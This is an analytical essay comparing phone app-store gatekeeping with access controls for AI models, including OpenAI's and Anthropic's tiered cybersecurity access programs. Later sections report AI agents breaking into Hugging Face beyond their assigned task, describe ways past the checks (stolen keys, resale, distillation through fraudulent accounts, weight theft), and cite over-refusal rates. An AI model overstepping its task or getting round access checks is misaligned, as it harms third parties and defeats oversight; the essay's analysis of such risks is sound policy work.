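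The judge also found Apple's app review imperfect. Apple had limited ability to catch apps that changed their behavior after approval. Its former head of app review put the error rate at about 15 percent in 2015, and the judge called the overall rate relatively small. The ruling doesn't define "error" precisely, so the rate can't be used to work out what share of harmful apps the review stopped.

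Apple used the Mac to argue that weaker rules lead to more malware. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac had a malware problem compared with the iPhone, and that 110 instances of malware got through in 2020 despite notarization. The judge gave this little weight. Federighi had said before the trial that he had no data comparing the two, Apple collected malware data only on the Mac, and until the lawsuit the company had consistently presented the Mac as safe. Even if he was right, she reasoned, the comparison would show the limits of an automated scan, not what happens when people review apps that developers then distribute themselves.

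The judge in Epic v. Apple was persuaded that Apple could review an app, sign it and return it to the developer to sell anywhere. Documents from the iPhone's early development showed that Apple had considered signing apps without controlling their distribution. Completely unrestricted sideloading would increase malware, which Epic hardly disputed. But most of the extra security came from the review, which Apple could require without owning the only store. The judge did not quantify how much the review or anything else contributed to security, and nobody had tried her alternative on the iPhone at the time.

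### When the owner wants to get past the gate

Most phone owners don't want malware, so they share the gatekeeper's goal of keeping it out. Game consoles are a harder test of gatekeeping because many owners want to play copied games or run their own programs, and they can work on the machine at home for as long as they like.

The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017 and runs only software that Nintendo has approved. In April 2018 security researchers disclosed a flaw in code permanently written into its main chip. Nintendo couldn't correct the flaw in the nearly 18 million consoles it had already sold. It changed the chip in new consoles within months, banned modified ones from its online service, and pursued people who sold products for bypassing its restrictions. In 2022 a US court sentenced Gary Bowser, a member of a group that sold them, to 40 months in prison. Prosecutors put game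 companies' losses at more than $65 million.

Nintendo could therefore never repair the flaw in the early consoles. It still went on to sell over 150 million Switches and more than a billion games, so the damage was bearable. Using a modified console took effort and risked losing access to the online service, and most people evidently preferred to buy games. Nintendo could also replace the faulty design in new consoles, which customers were buying every month.

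Nvidia tried something closer to a gate on open PCs. Its graphics cards are general-purpose chips, and in early 2021 miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying them in large numbers while gamers went without. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia would sell miners a separate product with no display outputs. This presumably also suited Nvidia commercially, because it could charge the two groups different prices.

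The limit failed within weeks, when Nvidia mistakenly released developer software in March 2021 that removed it on some machines. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that the company withdrew the software, but other websites already had copies. Nvidia put revised limits on later cards, and outsiders gradually recovered much of the lost speed. A complete bypass, which PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* says took a full year, appeared in early May 2022. Soon afterwards the mining company NiceHash said that every card in the series was fully or 90 percent unlocked, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. The limit no longer mattered after that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

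Even when it worked, the limit only made the cards less profitable for miners. It may have sent some miners to other products for a while, but there is no good count of how many extra cards reached gamers. Nvidia was also in a weaker position than Apple or Nintendo, because PC owners decide which version of its software to install. Withdrawing a bad release didn't remove it from anyone's machine. Miners could profit from every improvement, and once one had a working bypass, the others could copy it.

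### Why an imperfect gate can be worth having

A gate that lets some harmful apps through can still prevent most of the harm by removing them quickly, because an app usually does its damage one installation at a time. Shen and colleagues followed a family of apps that imitated banking and antivirus programs. Between January 2019 and February 2020, the number of its files active on Google Play fell from 322 to 106 a month, and the number of newly infected devices fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. These declines are consistent with faster removal preventing new infections, though other factors may have contributed.

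Faster removal can also make an attack unprofitable. Suppose a scammer makes $2 per installation, gets 100 installations a day, and spends $5,000 in fees, work and a stolen identity on each approved account. The scammer breaks even after 25 days. If the store usually removes the app in 20, the scheme loses money even if every app passes review. Without an identity check, the scammer might start again for $50, and the store would have to remove each app within six hours to prevent a profit. Google's point about repeat offenders therefore holds even if no reviewer looks at the app.

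All of this relies on the gatekeeper being able to withdraw approval, which limits later losses but can't undo earlier ones. Withdrawal does little against anything that people can copy and run on machines that don't check for approval. Nvidia found this with its own software, and an AI developer would find the same with leaked weights.

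## Who plays the manufacturer's part for an AI model

Apple can decide what runs on an iPhone because it built the check into the phone. AI models usually pass through several companies' hands, so anyone who wants to copy the phone maker's gate has to name the company that would operate it. The argument for copying the gate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Phone makers decide which software runs on their phones.
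2. They can do this because each phone checks for an approval that only the phone maker can grant.
3. Some party holds a comparable position over frontier AI models.
4. Therefore, that party can decide who may fine-tune or deploy those models.

The first two premises are true of the iPhone in most countries, apart from the leaks described above, and partly true of Android. The third is harder to judge because "comparable" is vague: OpenAI can turn a customer away, but so can a bank or a landlord. The conclusion follows only if the refusal still works when the customer goes elsewhere or gets the model some other way. A phone maker's refusal works because the phone enforces it, and ordinary AI servers contain no such check.

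### Control of execution and control of copies

Phone-style gatekeeping controls which apps a phone will run. The nurse in Bangkok could email her unapproved reminder app to every iPhone owner in Thailand, and none of their phones would install it, so Apple doesn't need to keep the file secret.

The developer of a hosted model controls copies of it by deciding who gets to hold the weights. Outsiders can't run Anthropic's Claude on their own servers because they don't have its weights. If an employee posted the weights on a public website, any company with enough chips could run the model, and the company's servers would not check whether Anthropic had agreed.

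Both kinds of control depend on a secret, but Apple's is easier to keep. A private signing key is a short number that a company can lock in an offline device and use only to sign software. A model's host has to load the weights onto every group of machines that answers customers. The size of the file gives some protection, although a thief needs to copy it only once. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, and an alert host might notice and stop the transfer.

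A developer can't withdraw leaked weights the way Apple withdraws a bad app. It has to hope that its next model makes the stolen one obsolete.

While the weights remain secret, the host has closer control over how people use its model than a phone maker has over apps. Apple examines an app before release but sees little of what people do with it afterwards. A host computes every answer on machines it controls, so it can refuse one request and answer the next, or change a rule for all its customers at once. For example, the host of the model behind a face-swapping app could check the photos and instructions that users send.

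### Developer, cloud provider and chip maker

The AI developer's role is closest to the phone maker's. It holds the weights of the models it hosts and can set terms for anyone who wants to use, fine-tune or build on those models. Its authority covers only its own models, as Apple's covers only Apple's devices. However, an app developer rejected by Apple loses access to most iPhone users, while a company rejected by one AI developer can often put a rival's model in the same product and sell it to the same customers. A developer that has released a model's weights can no longer act as gatekeeper for that model.

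A gate run by the AI developer also doesn't restrict the developer itself. Apple's own apps don't need an outside reviewer's approval either, but the App Store's rules exist mainly to deal with thousands of outside companies that Apple has no other reason to trust. The developer of a frontier model has the most capable versions and the most freedom to retrain them, so its own staff are the first people to consider when deciding who may fine-tune or deploy the model. Only an outside body, such as a government, could act as their gatekeeper.

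The cloud provider owns the machines and controls how they start up, so it has more of the phone maker's control over hardware than the AI developer does. It can turn customers away or close their accounts. But customers rent the machines to run their own programs, and the provider usually promises not to look at their data. It may know that a customer has rented 5,000 chips without knowing whether the customer is training a language model or simulating the weather. When a cloud provider sells access to another company's hosted model, it normally applies that company's conditions as well as its own.

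The chip maker is the literal manufacturer, but for now it mostly controls who can buy its chips. A typical AI chip runs whatever its owner loads. Nvidia tried to make its graphics cards slow down when mining cryptocurrency, but the restriction first failed within weeks. Researchers have proposed chips that would block unapproved work.

Google fills all of these roles and also runs an app store. If a start-up wanted to offer a medical chatbot on Android, Google could deny it the Gemini models, refuse to rent it chips, and remove its app from Play. The start-up could still use another company's model on another company's cloud and offer the app from its own website. These refusals would hurt the start-up badly, but would stop it only if it had no good alternatives to Google.

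Owning the machines doesn't automatically make Google the gatekeeper for the models that run on them. Apple offers its own large model through Private Cloud Compute. This service used to run only on Apple's servers, but Apple is now extending it to Google Cloud, where it uses Nvidia chips, according to heise online's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers*. 9to5Mac reports that iPhones now ask for users' permission before sending data to Google's servers for some AI features. Apple still decides which apps may use its model. Google could presumably end the arrangement, but that would reduce capacity for all of Apple's customers, not let Google choose among them.

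The third premise is therefore true of an AI developer and its hosted models, but not for the reason given in the second premise. The developer can refuse people because they have no copy of the weights. It has much less power over who fine-tunes or deploys AI in general, and that power shrinks further whenever someone releases the weights of a comparable model.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, gave the fullest early account of this kind of control in *Structured Access* (2022). He proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their AI systems instead of distributing them.

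A file of weights is both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work when loaded onto the right computer. A developer can let others use the tool without giving them the file.

Shevlane thinks that publishing part of the information is a poor substitute, because no amount of it enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried this with the chatbot DialoGPT. They worried that its answers were often offensive, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer also can't take back published information or stop recipients from sharing it.

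Structured access needs two sets of controls. One set, use controls, governs who may use the system and for what. Some use controls are part of the software, such as a second model that filters the answers, and others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the text in and refuse access to customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. The second method keeps the model useful to other people, but the developer has to find out what its customers are doing.

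Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls. Someone with the weights can retrain the model until it does what its developer had prevented. Someone with the training code and data can build a new version without the safety measures. Even a customer who sees only the model's answers can train an imitation on them, which is one reason to limit how many requests each customer can send.

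Both sets can in principle work on the user's own machine. Shevlane describes license keys, models whose performance collapses if anyone changes the weights, and encrypted weights that work properly only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can store. The last method comes close to a phone's control over what code runs. He still calls local deployment "an uphill struggle", because the user controls the computer and the developer can't see what happens on it. But local deployment may be unavoidable for products such as self-driving cars, which can't rely on a constant internet connection.

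He prefers the cloud because it lets the developer watch for misuse, block a customer, give different customers different functions, and withdraw a function that proves dangerous. The developer can also allow some of what open release allows. For example, it could vet a fine-tuning job and run it for the customer, or let outside researchers study the model's inner workings without giving them a copy.

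His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered over the network. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It was keen to prevent customers from building open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. In November 2022 OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. A developer that can tighten its rules overnight when it discovers a danger can also loosen them overnight when its plans change.

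Shevlane also compares AI with laboratories that make DNA to order. A laboratory can screen each order for sequences that could help someone build a biological weapon, which resembles hosting a model. But laboratories can't screen DNA that customers make on their own machines. As these machines become more common, some scientists want manufacturers to fit them with locks that limit what they can make, similar to a phone maker's gate.

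### Does structured access centralize power?

Shevlane anticipates the objection that his proposal gives too much power to AI developers, who have a commercial interest in selling access and may not have to account for their decisions. He gives three replies.

First, the developer does not have to make the decisions alone. Governments or independent bodies could set rules about who gets which capabilities, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and could require developers to give outside researchers access. He also suggests a central service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who can use them. Of the arrangements he describes, this is the closest to an app store for models.

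Second, giving everyone a copy of a model frees them to use it as they like but gives them no power over how others use it. Shevlane borrows this distinction between freedom and power from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Releasing the model also makes it harder for any community to set common rules.

Third, the weak may not benefit most from wide availability. If anyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still hold the power to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't turn an AI surveillance system on the boss. Structured access could even protect people from the powerful, for instance if developers refused to serve governments that wanted AI for political repression.

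The second reply is the most interesting, but it leaves out the protection that people gain by holding a copy. A company with a model's weights has something like what Hohfeld called an immunity, which prevents someone else from changing a person's position. The developer can't charge the company more, withdraw the model or close its account. Many supporters of open weights care more about this than about having a vote. Shevlane is right that downloading a model is not democracy. Whether structured access is any more democratic depends on his first reply, and a developer can put the technical controls in place long before any government or independent body sets rules for them.

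### From the phone's gate to the AI host's

The table below matches each part of the iPhone's gate with its nearest equivalent for a hosted model and for downloaded weights.

| Part of the phone gate | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Key fixed in hardware | None; secrecy of the weights takes its place | None on ordinary AI chips |
| Verified start-up | The host can verify its own servers | None that the developer controls |
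| Code signing | A login or secret key with each request | A signature can show who made the weights, but machines also run unsigned ones |
| Registered identity | Identity check before an account opens | Possible at the first download only |
| App review | Review of a customer's purpose, product or training data | None after release |
| Entitlement | Permission for one account to use a restricted function, as in OpenAI's access tiers | None |
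| Sandbox | Limits on the files, tools and websites the model can reach | The same limits, if the user sets them |
| Revocation | Closing an account or withdrawing the model | None for existing copies |
| Contract and law | Terms of service, and laws against breaking into servers | A license, usually with no technical lock behind it |

Code signing has the weakest equivalent for a hosted model. A signature identifies the exact program that Apple approved. An API key shows which account sent a request, but the customer may have changed the product since the host reviewed it, or given the key to someone else.

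The sandbox is unusual because the device maker can still supply it. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) reports that Apple will add controls to the Mac setting that lets a program read nearly all of a user's files. Apple cited new risks from AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The controls will limit what an agent can reach on that Mac, whichever company trained its model.

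Organizations can also control what runs on the machines they manage. Apple lets them specify which apps can open on their iPhones and which programs can run on their Macs, so an employer could block a program that runs downloaded models. But these checks apply to programs, not to model weights, which are data. Even on ordinary iPhones, Apple has approved apps that let users download and run open-weight models. Apple's signature covers the app but not the weights a user later loads into it. Apple's app approval is the strictest control in common use, yet it doesn't restrict which models people run among those small enough to fit on a phone.

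### App stores and "nudify" apps

Phone makers' existing gatekeeping has already led to a dispute over AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, often called "nudify" apps. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight of them and Google five. Most of the 13 were advertised as face-swapping tools. TechSpot reports that in his letters Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images because they hosted the apps, processed the payments and kept a share. He told reporters that making such images was "illegal, harmful and completely unacceptable", according to ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues*.

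Chiu was relying on a California law he had sponsored. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the law extends liability beyond those who make the images to people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the conduct. A store that takes a commission after several warnings is an obvious target. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps, was closing their developers' accounts, and was contacting the developers of others, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), which cites the companies' statements to TechCrunch.

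The city had already tried to stop this kind of service without a gatekeeper to pressure. In August 2024 it sued the owners of 16 websites that offered the same service (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). Ten months later, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reported ten closures and a settlement in which one company paid $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. Apple, by contrast, removed three apps within days. A government that can pressure a gatekeeper avoids a great deal of litigation, though a developer whose app is removed can still move to a website.

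Apple then tightened its guidelines, which since October 16 have explicitly covered AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent. Under a new rule, developers who hide a function such as nudification until after review also risk expulsion, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. The change may not add much. Apple's earlier rules already prohibited these apps, as Sherman (2026) notes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, citing a *Wired* investigation that later found a network of more than 400 apps people could use to make such images. Sherman campaigns for legal action against the stores, but she is right about the old rules. The stores' own search features have made matters worse by suggesting new searches that led to more nudify apps, the Tech Transparency Project found. It also found that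 31 of the apps it identified had ratings suitable for minors.

In one case, an app store influenced a company that trains its own models. Users were making sexualized images of real people with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Early in 2026 Apple warned xAI that it might remove Grok from the App Store, and approved an update only after xAI had added safeguards, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), which draws on reporting by 9to5Mac. Apple had this influence because xAI wanted to reach iPhone users. But Sherman reports that Grok was still in both stores in December, when Virginia and Oregon had just sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualized images made with Grok.

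Apple never controlled whether Grok's models existed, how xAI trained them or who could use them in a web browser. Of the four kinds of access, Apple controls part of one, building a product for other people, and only when the product is an app for its devices. That control is still useful because many people who would try a free app from a familiar store probably wouldn't look for an obscure website. But a company can fine-tune an image model to produce nudes without dealing with an app store.

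### Apple's entitlement for its server model

Apple has a much stronger position with its own server model, because it holds the weights and makes the devices that send the requests. It controls access with an entitlement, like those for sensitive functions on the iPhone. Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* requires developers to belong to the App Store Small Business Program, for developers with less than $1 million a year in revenue, and to have had fewer than two million first-time downloads. The entitlement covers testing and apps distributed through the App Store. Developers who meet the conditions pay nothing for the model, and those who outgrow them have six months to switch to something else.

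These conditions limit Apple's costs and reward developers for using its store. None of them concerns what the app does with the model. Gruber (2026), who writes about Apple on Daring Fireball, concluded that for this year the service is mainly for Apple's own assistant, Siri. Reece (2026), an independent developer, agreed and added that he couldn't use it in a Mac app he distributes outside the store. An entitlement can therefore look like a safety measure but serve a purely commercial purpose.

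In July 2026, Mac apps from outside Apple's store could access the server model without the required entitlement, while sandboxed apps from the store could not, according to Daring Fireball's *TwoMillionKit* (2026).

The rule was still in force in August. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Is Small Business Program enrollment (incl. banking/tax info) really required*, a Japanese company asked whether it had to supply bank details and US tax forms just to evaluate the model. Someone, apparently from Apple's staff, replied that the company currently had to join the program to apply for the entitlement, but that anyone with the latest Mac system could try the same model directly. Another developer on the forum quoted Apple's terms, which forbid programs from using its models this way "except as expressly permitted". A guide from The Eclectic Light Company (2026) shows that the Mac feature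 providing this direct access was still available in October. The technical gap was therefore probably still open, and only the contract barred developers from using it.

The gap gave nobody a copy of Apple's weights, so Apple still controlled who had copies. Its control over who could build on the model was weaker, because it let Mac owners use the model, and on an open computer a program can generally do what its owner can do. The sandbox prevents this in store apps, and every ordinary iPhone app has one. AI developers that sell access over the network usually avoid the problem by giving each customer a secret key, checking it on their own servers and charging that customer for every request. They don't have to trust the customer's computer, but they still have to decide who should get a key.

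## Gating the use of models that stay on the developer's servers

At the end of 2026, the leading AI companies offer their most capable hosted models on different terms to different people. For most purposes, a customer needs little more than an account and a way to pay. The companies closely check a customer's identity and purpose mainly in a few subjects where a capable model could do serious harm, such as biology and computer security. Security requests are especially hard to screen because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A defender often has to write an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw, to find out whether the flaw matters, and a criminal could use the same exploit.

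OpenAI vets defenders through Daybreak, which includes a program it started earlier in 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber.

### Standard, Blue and Red access

When someone sends a security request to an OpenAI model, a separate screening system may block it before the model finishes answering, or the model may refuse because OpenAI trained it to. OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels, Blue and Red, that loosen these safeguards. OpenAI launched them in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). At launch, Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's main models, and Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

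OpenAI compared them on a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login. Sol completed 1.5 percent with the screening and 2.0 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Removing the screening therefore makes little difference when the model itself still refuses. These requests go beyond the work Blue is meant for, so Blue may still be useful for that work.

The rules now vary by model, as OpenAI sets out in its guide to Daybreak. The table gives four examples.

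| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

People without approval can still get help reviewing and patching code. Blue is for defensive jobs such as analyzing malware or investigating a break-in, and Red is for simulated attacks and research into new flaws. Some requests remain prohibited even with Red.

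OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with an earlier generation of models. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites, and offered a harmless version scanner instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted that request, built the attack tool and used it to break into a test server.

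### One company's application

Suppose a company makes a firewall, a product that filters network traffic, and its engineers want to use GPT-5.6-Cyber to attack their own code before anyone else does. The company needs Red to do this.

Any of the engineers can start the application, but an administrator of the company's OpenAI account has to submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security skills, the work it plans and the account it expects to use. Persona, a firm that verifies identities, then emails the company's contact to check the business itself. After that, OpenAI does its own checks and decides whether the company qualifies for Blue, Red or both. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

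OpenAI leaves the new access switched off after it approves a company. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the company must first have its staff log in through single sign-on, a central login that the company manages. An owner of its OpenAI account then turns on Red in a project, a compartment of the account with its own secret keys. The owner can't use the default project, and OpenAI wants Daybreak kept apart from any traffic from the company's customers.

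About 15 minutes later, an engineer can take a key from that project and send the first request. The request has to name the model and ask for Red access. OpenAI suggests the React exploit as a test, run only on the engineer's own machine. If everything works, the attack succeeds against a vulnerable copy of the software and fails against a patched one. If the model refuses, the cause might be a wrong key, a missing setting or OpenAI's policy, and the engineer has to work out which.

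The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval. By default, it accepts requests made with a key only if they come from network addresses the company has registered. OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety rules (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). At its launch on November 5, OpenAI offered it to only a handful of customers and planned to include all Red customers over the following weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

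Ordinary approval lets the firewall company use Daybreak itself, but not resell it, build it into the firewall or pass customers' requests through it. The onboarding guide also excludes security services for outsiders, so a consultancy that tests banks' networks would need a different arrangement even if every bank consented. OpenAI runs a partner program for such firms, in which either the partner's trained staff operate the model and give the client the results, or the partner's product offers a few approved functions.

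### Hardware keys and lost approval

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and prove their identity. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that holds a private signing key and never releases it. At login, OpenAI's server sends the device a new challenge to sign. A fake login page can capture a typed password, but it can't get anything from the device that a thief could use later. OpenAI also requires attestation, in which the device proves what model it is. A login key stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify.

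People who turn off the extra account security, or no longer have a qualifying device registered, can lose their approval. Fixing the problem doesn't restore it, so they have to prove their identity and apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks. Applicants are a little better off than developers who dealt with mobile carriers in the 2000s, because OpenAI publishes the basic requirements, but they have no more chance to contest a refusal.

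OpenAI's verification process has also had a technical error. After finding it, OpenAI withdrew Blue from the individuals affected, apologized and asked them to reapply. Its guide doesn't describe the error or give the number of accounts affected.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic began by admitting far fewer customers. In April 2026 it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which are gatekeepers for other developers' software but needed Anthropic's approval to use the model. According to IDM, organizations that joined later first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

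A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its own program. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, as OpenAI chose a few customers to receive GPT-6 Cyber first and Anthropic has opened its program to more applicants.

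Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names at the same price. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which let the company offer it to everyone. Organizations must apply for Mythos through a verification program for security or for the life sciences. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the arrangement in June, when a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests on some sensitive topics.

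In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing Cyber Verification Program and created three levels of access. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) describes who qualifies for each. Public bodies, companies and universities can apply for defensive access. Red-team access adds simulated attacks, except for work that could cause large-scale damage. Specialized access is for a few organizations that test the protections of systems such as power grids, air traffic and transfers between banks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), existing members move to the specialized level, while new applicants for it go through vetting that involves the US government.

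Shao reports that Google has a similar arrangement, the Fairwind Program, which lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

When everybody uses one model, only the safeguards separate an ordinary Fable customer from the abilities of Mythos, and anyone who gets around them doesn't need approval. A separately trained model such as GPT-6 Cyber may be only slightly safer in practice. An outsider who tricks the public model still hasn't reached the special one, but OpenAI gave its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra the same "Critical" rating. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger.

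### Countries, owners and cloud partners

The companies also refuse customers because of where they are. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions. People in other regions can use ChatGPT but can't get approval for Daybreak, whatever their qualifications.

In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. It was concerned that governments there could force those companies to share data or help intelligence services. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would be refused even with a local address and staff, but a firm with a 49 percent Chinese shareholder could still qualify. Tracing the real owners through several holding companies is also much harder than checking a passport.

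When a cloud partner also sells a developer's models, what the partner checks depends on the product. For ordinary models, it may admit customers under its own rules, including some the developer blocks. When OpenAI began blocking direct access from China in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure service, on servers outside China.

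Developers still decide who can use their restricted models when cloud providers offer them. Amazon offers Daybreak through Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, but customers must get OpenAI's approval and then arrange access with Amazon. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* lists Bedrock and Google's cloud among the places where Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had chosen those members. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also covers accounts held with a cloud provider. Although the provider handles the account and billing, Anthropic decides which customers may have fewer safeguards.

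### Differences from a phone entitlement

Daybreak and Anthropic's program resemble the entitlements on an iPhone, such as the one that lets an app sound an alarm on a muted phone. In both cases a known party gets one extra permission, and the gatekeeper can take it back.

Unlike Apple, OpenAI sees each request as it arrives, so it can approve a firewall company and still refuse an engineer there who asks for a particular exploit. The customer's confidential work therefore passes through OpenAI's systems.

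But "authorized security research" is broader and less clearly defined than an alarm. Whether an attack is legal depends largely on facts outside the request. If an engineer asks the model to break into a server, the wording may be the same whether the company owns the server, has the owner's permission or is lying. OpenAI makes customers promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. It can look for suspicious patterns, but it generally can't confirm from customers' requests that they are keeping that promise.

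An honest customer doesn't guarantee safe use either, because the model can go beyond its instructions. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that puts a difficult task next to several easy but forbidden targets. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 5.51 percent of the runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent, or seven in every 10,000. Adding safety instructions brought the newer model's rate to zero in the test.

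### Getting past the checks

People who can't get approval honestly can try to use someone else's. In late 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had collected customers' secret keys for its Azure service, apparently in part from public websites where customers had exposed them. The group used the keys to make forbidden images with OpenAI's models and sold access to others. The customers had passed whatever checks Microsoft made, but those checks didn't cover the people who later held their keys.

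Hardware security keys and registered network addresses make stolen access to GPT-6 Cyber harder to use. A criminal who steals a key normally can't use it from outside the approved company's network, but an intruder already inside that network can, and so can an employee who runs requests for a friend. OpenAI might notice an unusual pattern of requests, but misuse may be hard to spot because a security team's normal work already includes many attacks.

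False identities are easier for an applicant to use than for the company to detect. A business check can establish that a firm exists and who its directors are, but a real firm can still want exploits for a bad reason. As with Google's rule for Android developers, the check works best against repeat offenders. Vetting a few hundred organizations for Mythos is more manageable than vetting millions of app developers, so Anthropic can ask each one more questions.

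**Resale** gives many unapproved users access through one approved account. OpenAI and Anthropic can look for and close accounts that are active around the clock or send unrelated kinds of work. Resale is easiest to hide among ordinary accounts, which are numerous and easy to replace. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting millions of Claude's answers through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic didn't allow use of Claude from China, but it said that services reselling access had helped the companies.

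The companies allegedly trained their own models on Claude's answers to copy its behavior. Cost isn't much of an obstacle to collecting the answers. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens (short fragments of text) of output, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $40,000, plus a smaller charge for the questions. If the answers were spread over 20,000 accounts, each account would receive 50, which wouldn't look odd for an ordinary customer.

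Special levels of access offer some protection against copying. A copier with ordinary accounts can collect only the outputs that the safeguards allow, so it would learn much about how Claude writes software but little directly about how Mythos writes exploits. The copier's model could still get better at writing exploits, because a model that improves at programming usually improves at attacking programs too.

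**Theft of the weights** would bypass all of these checks. Running a model in several companies' data centers gives its developer more places to protect, and sharing copies with customers is riskier still. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models, which the customer had received before any public release. Anthropic's approved customers never hold the weights of Mythos, so a dishonest employee at one of them can misuse the model but can't publish it.

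Closing an account stops further use, but the attacker keeps whatever the model has already produced. Quick removal works well against harmful apps, but an exploit keeps working until the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. According to Shao, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. An attacker with the same access for a few weeks could collect a stock of exploits that OpenAI could not recall. A gate for this kind of model therefore has to keep out more malicious people at the start than an app store does.

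### Researchers who are refused

Stricter admission also keeps out people with good reasons to apply. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates with all the leading models. Even approved researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had offered specifically for their work, kept refusing their requests. The model completed only 57.3 percent of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced tasks.

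Anthropic said in June that Fable's safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that some of the affected requests were harmless. The average is a poor guide to how often security researchers are affected, because most Fable sessions presumably have nothing to do with security. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models block most cyber work, so a researcher without approval might run into the safeguards every day.

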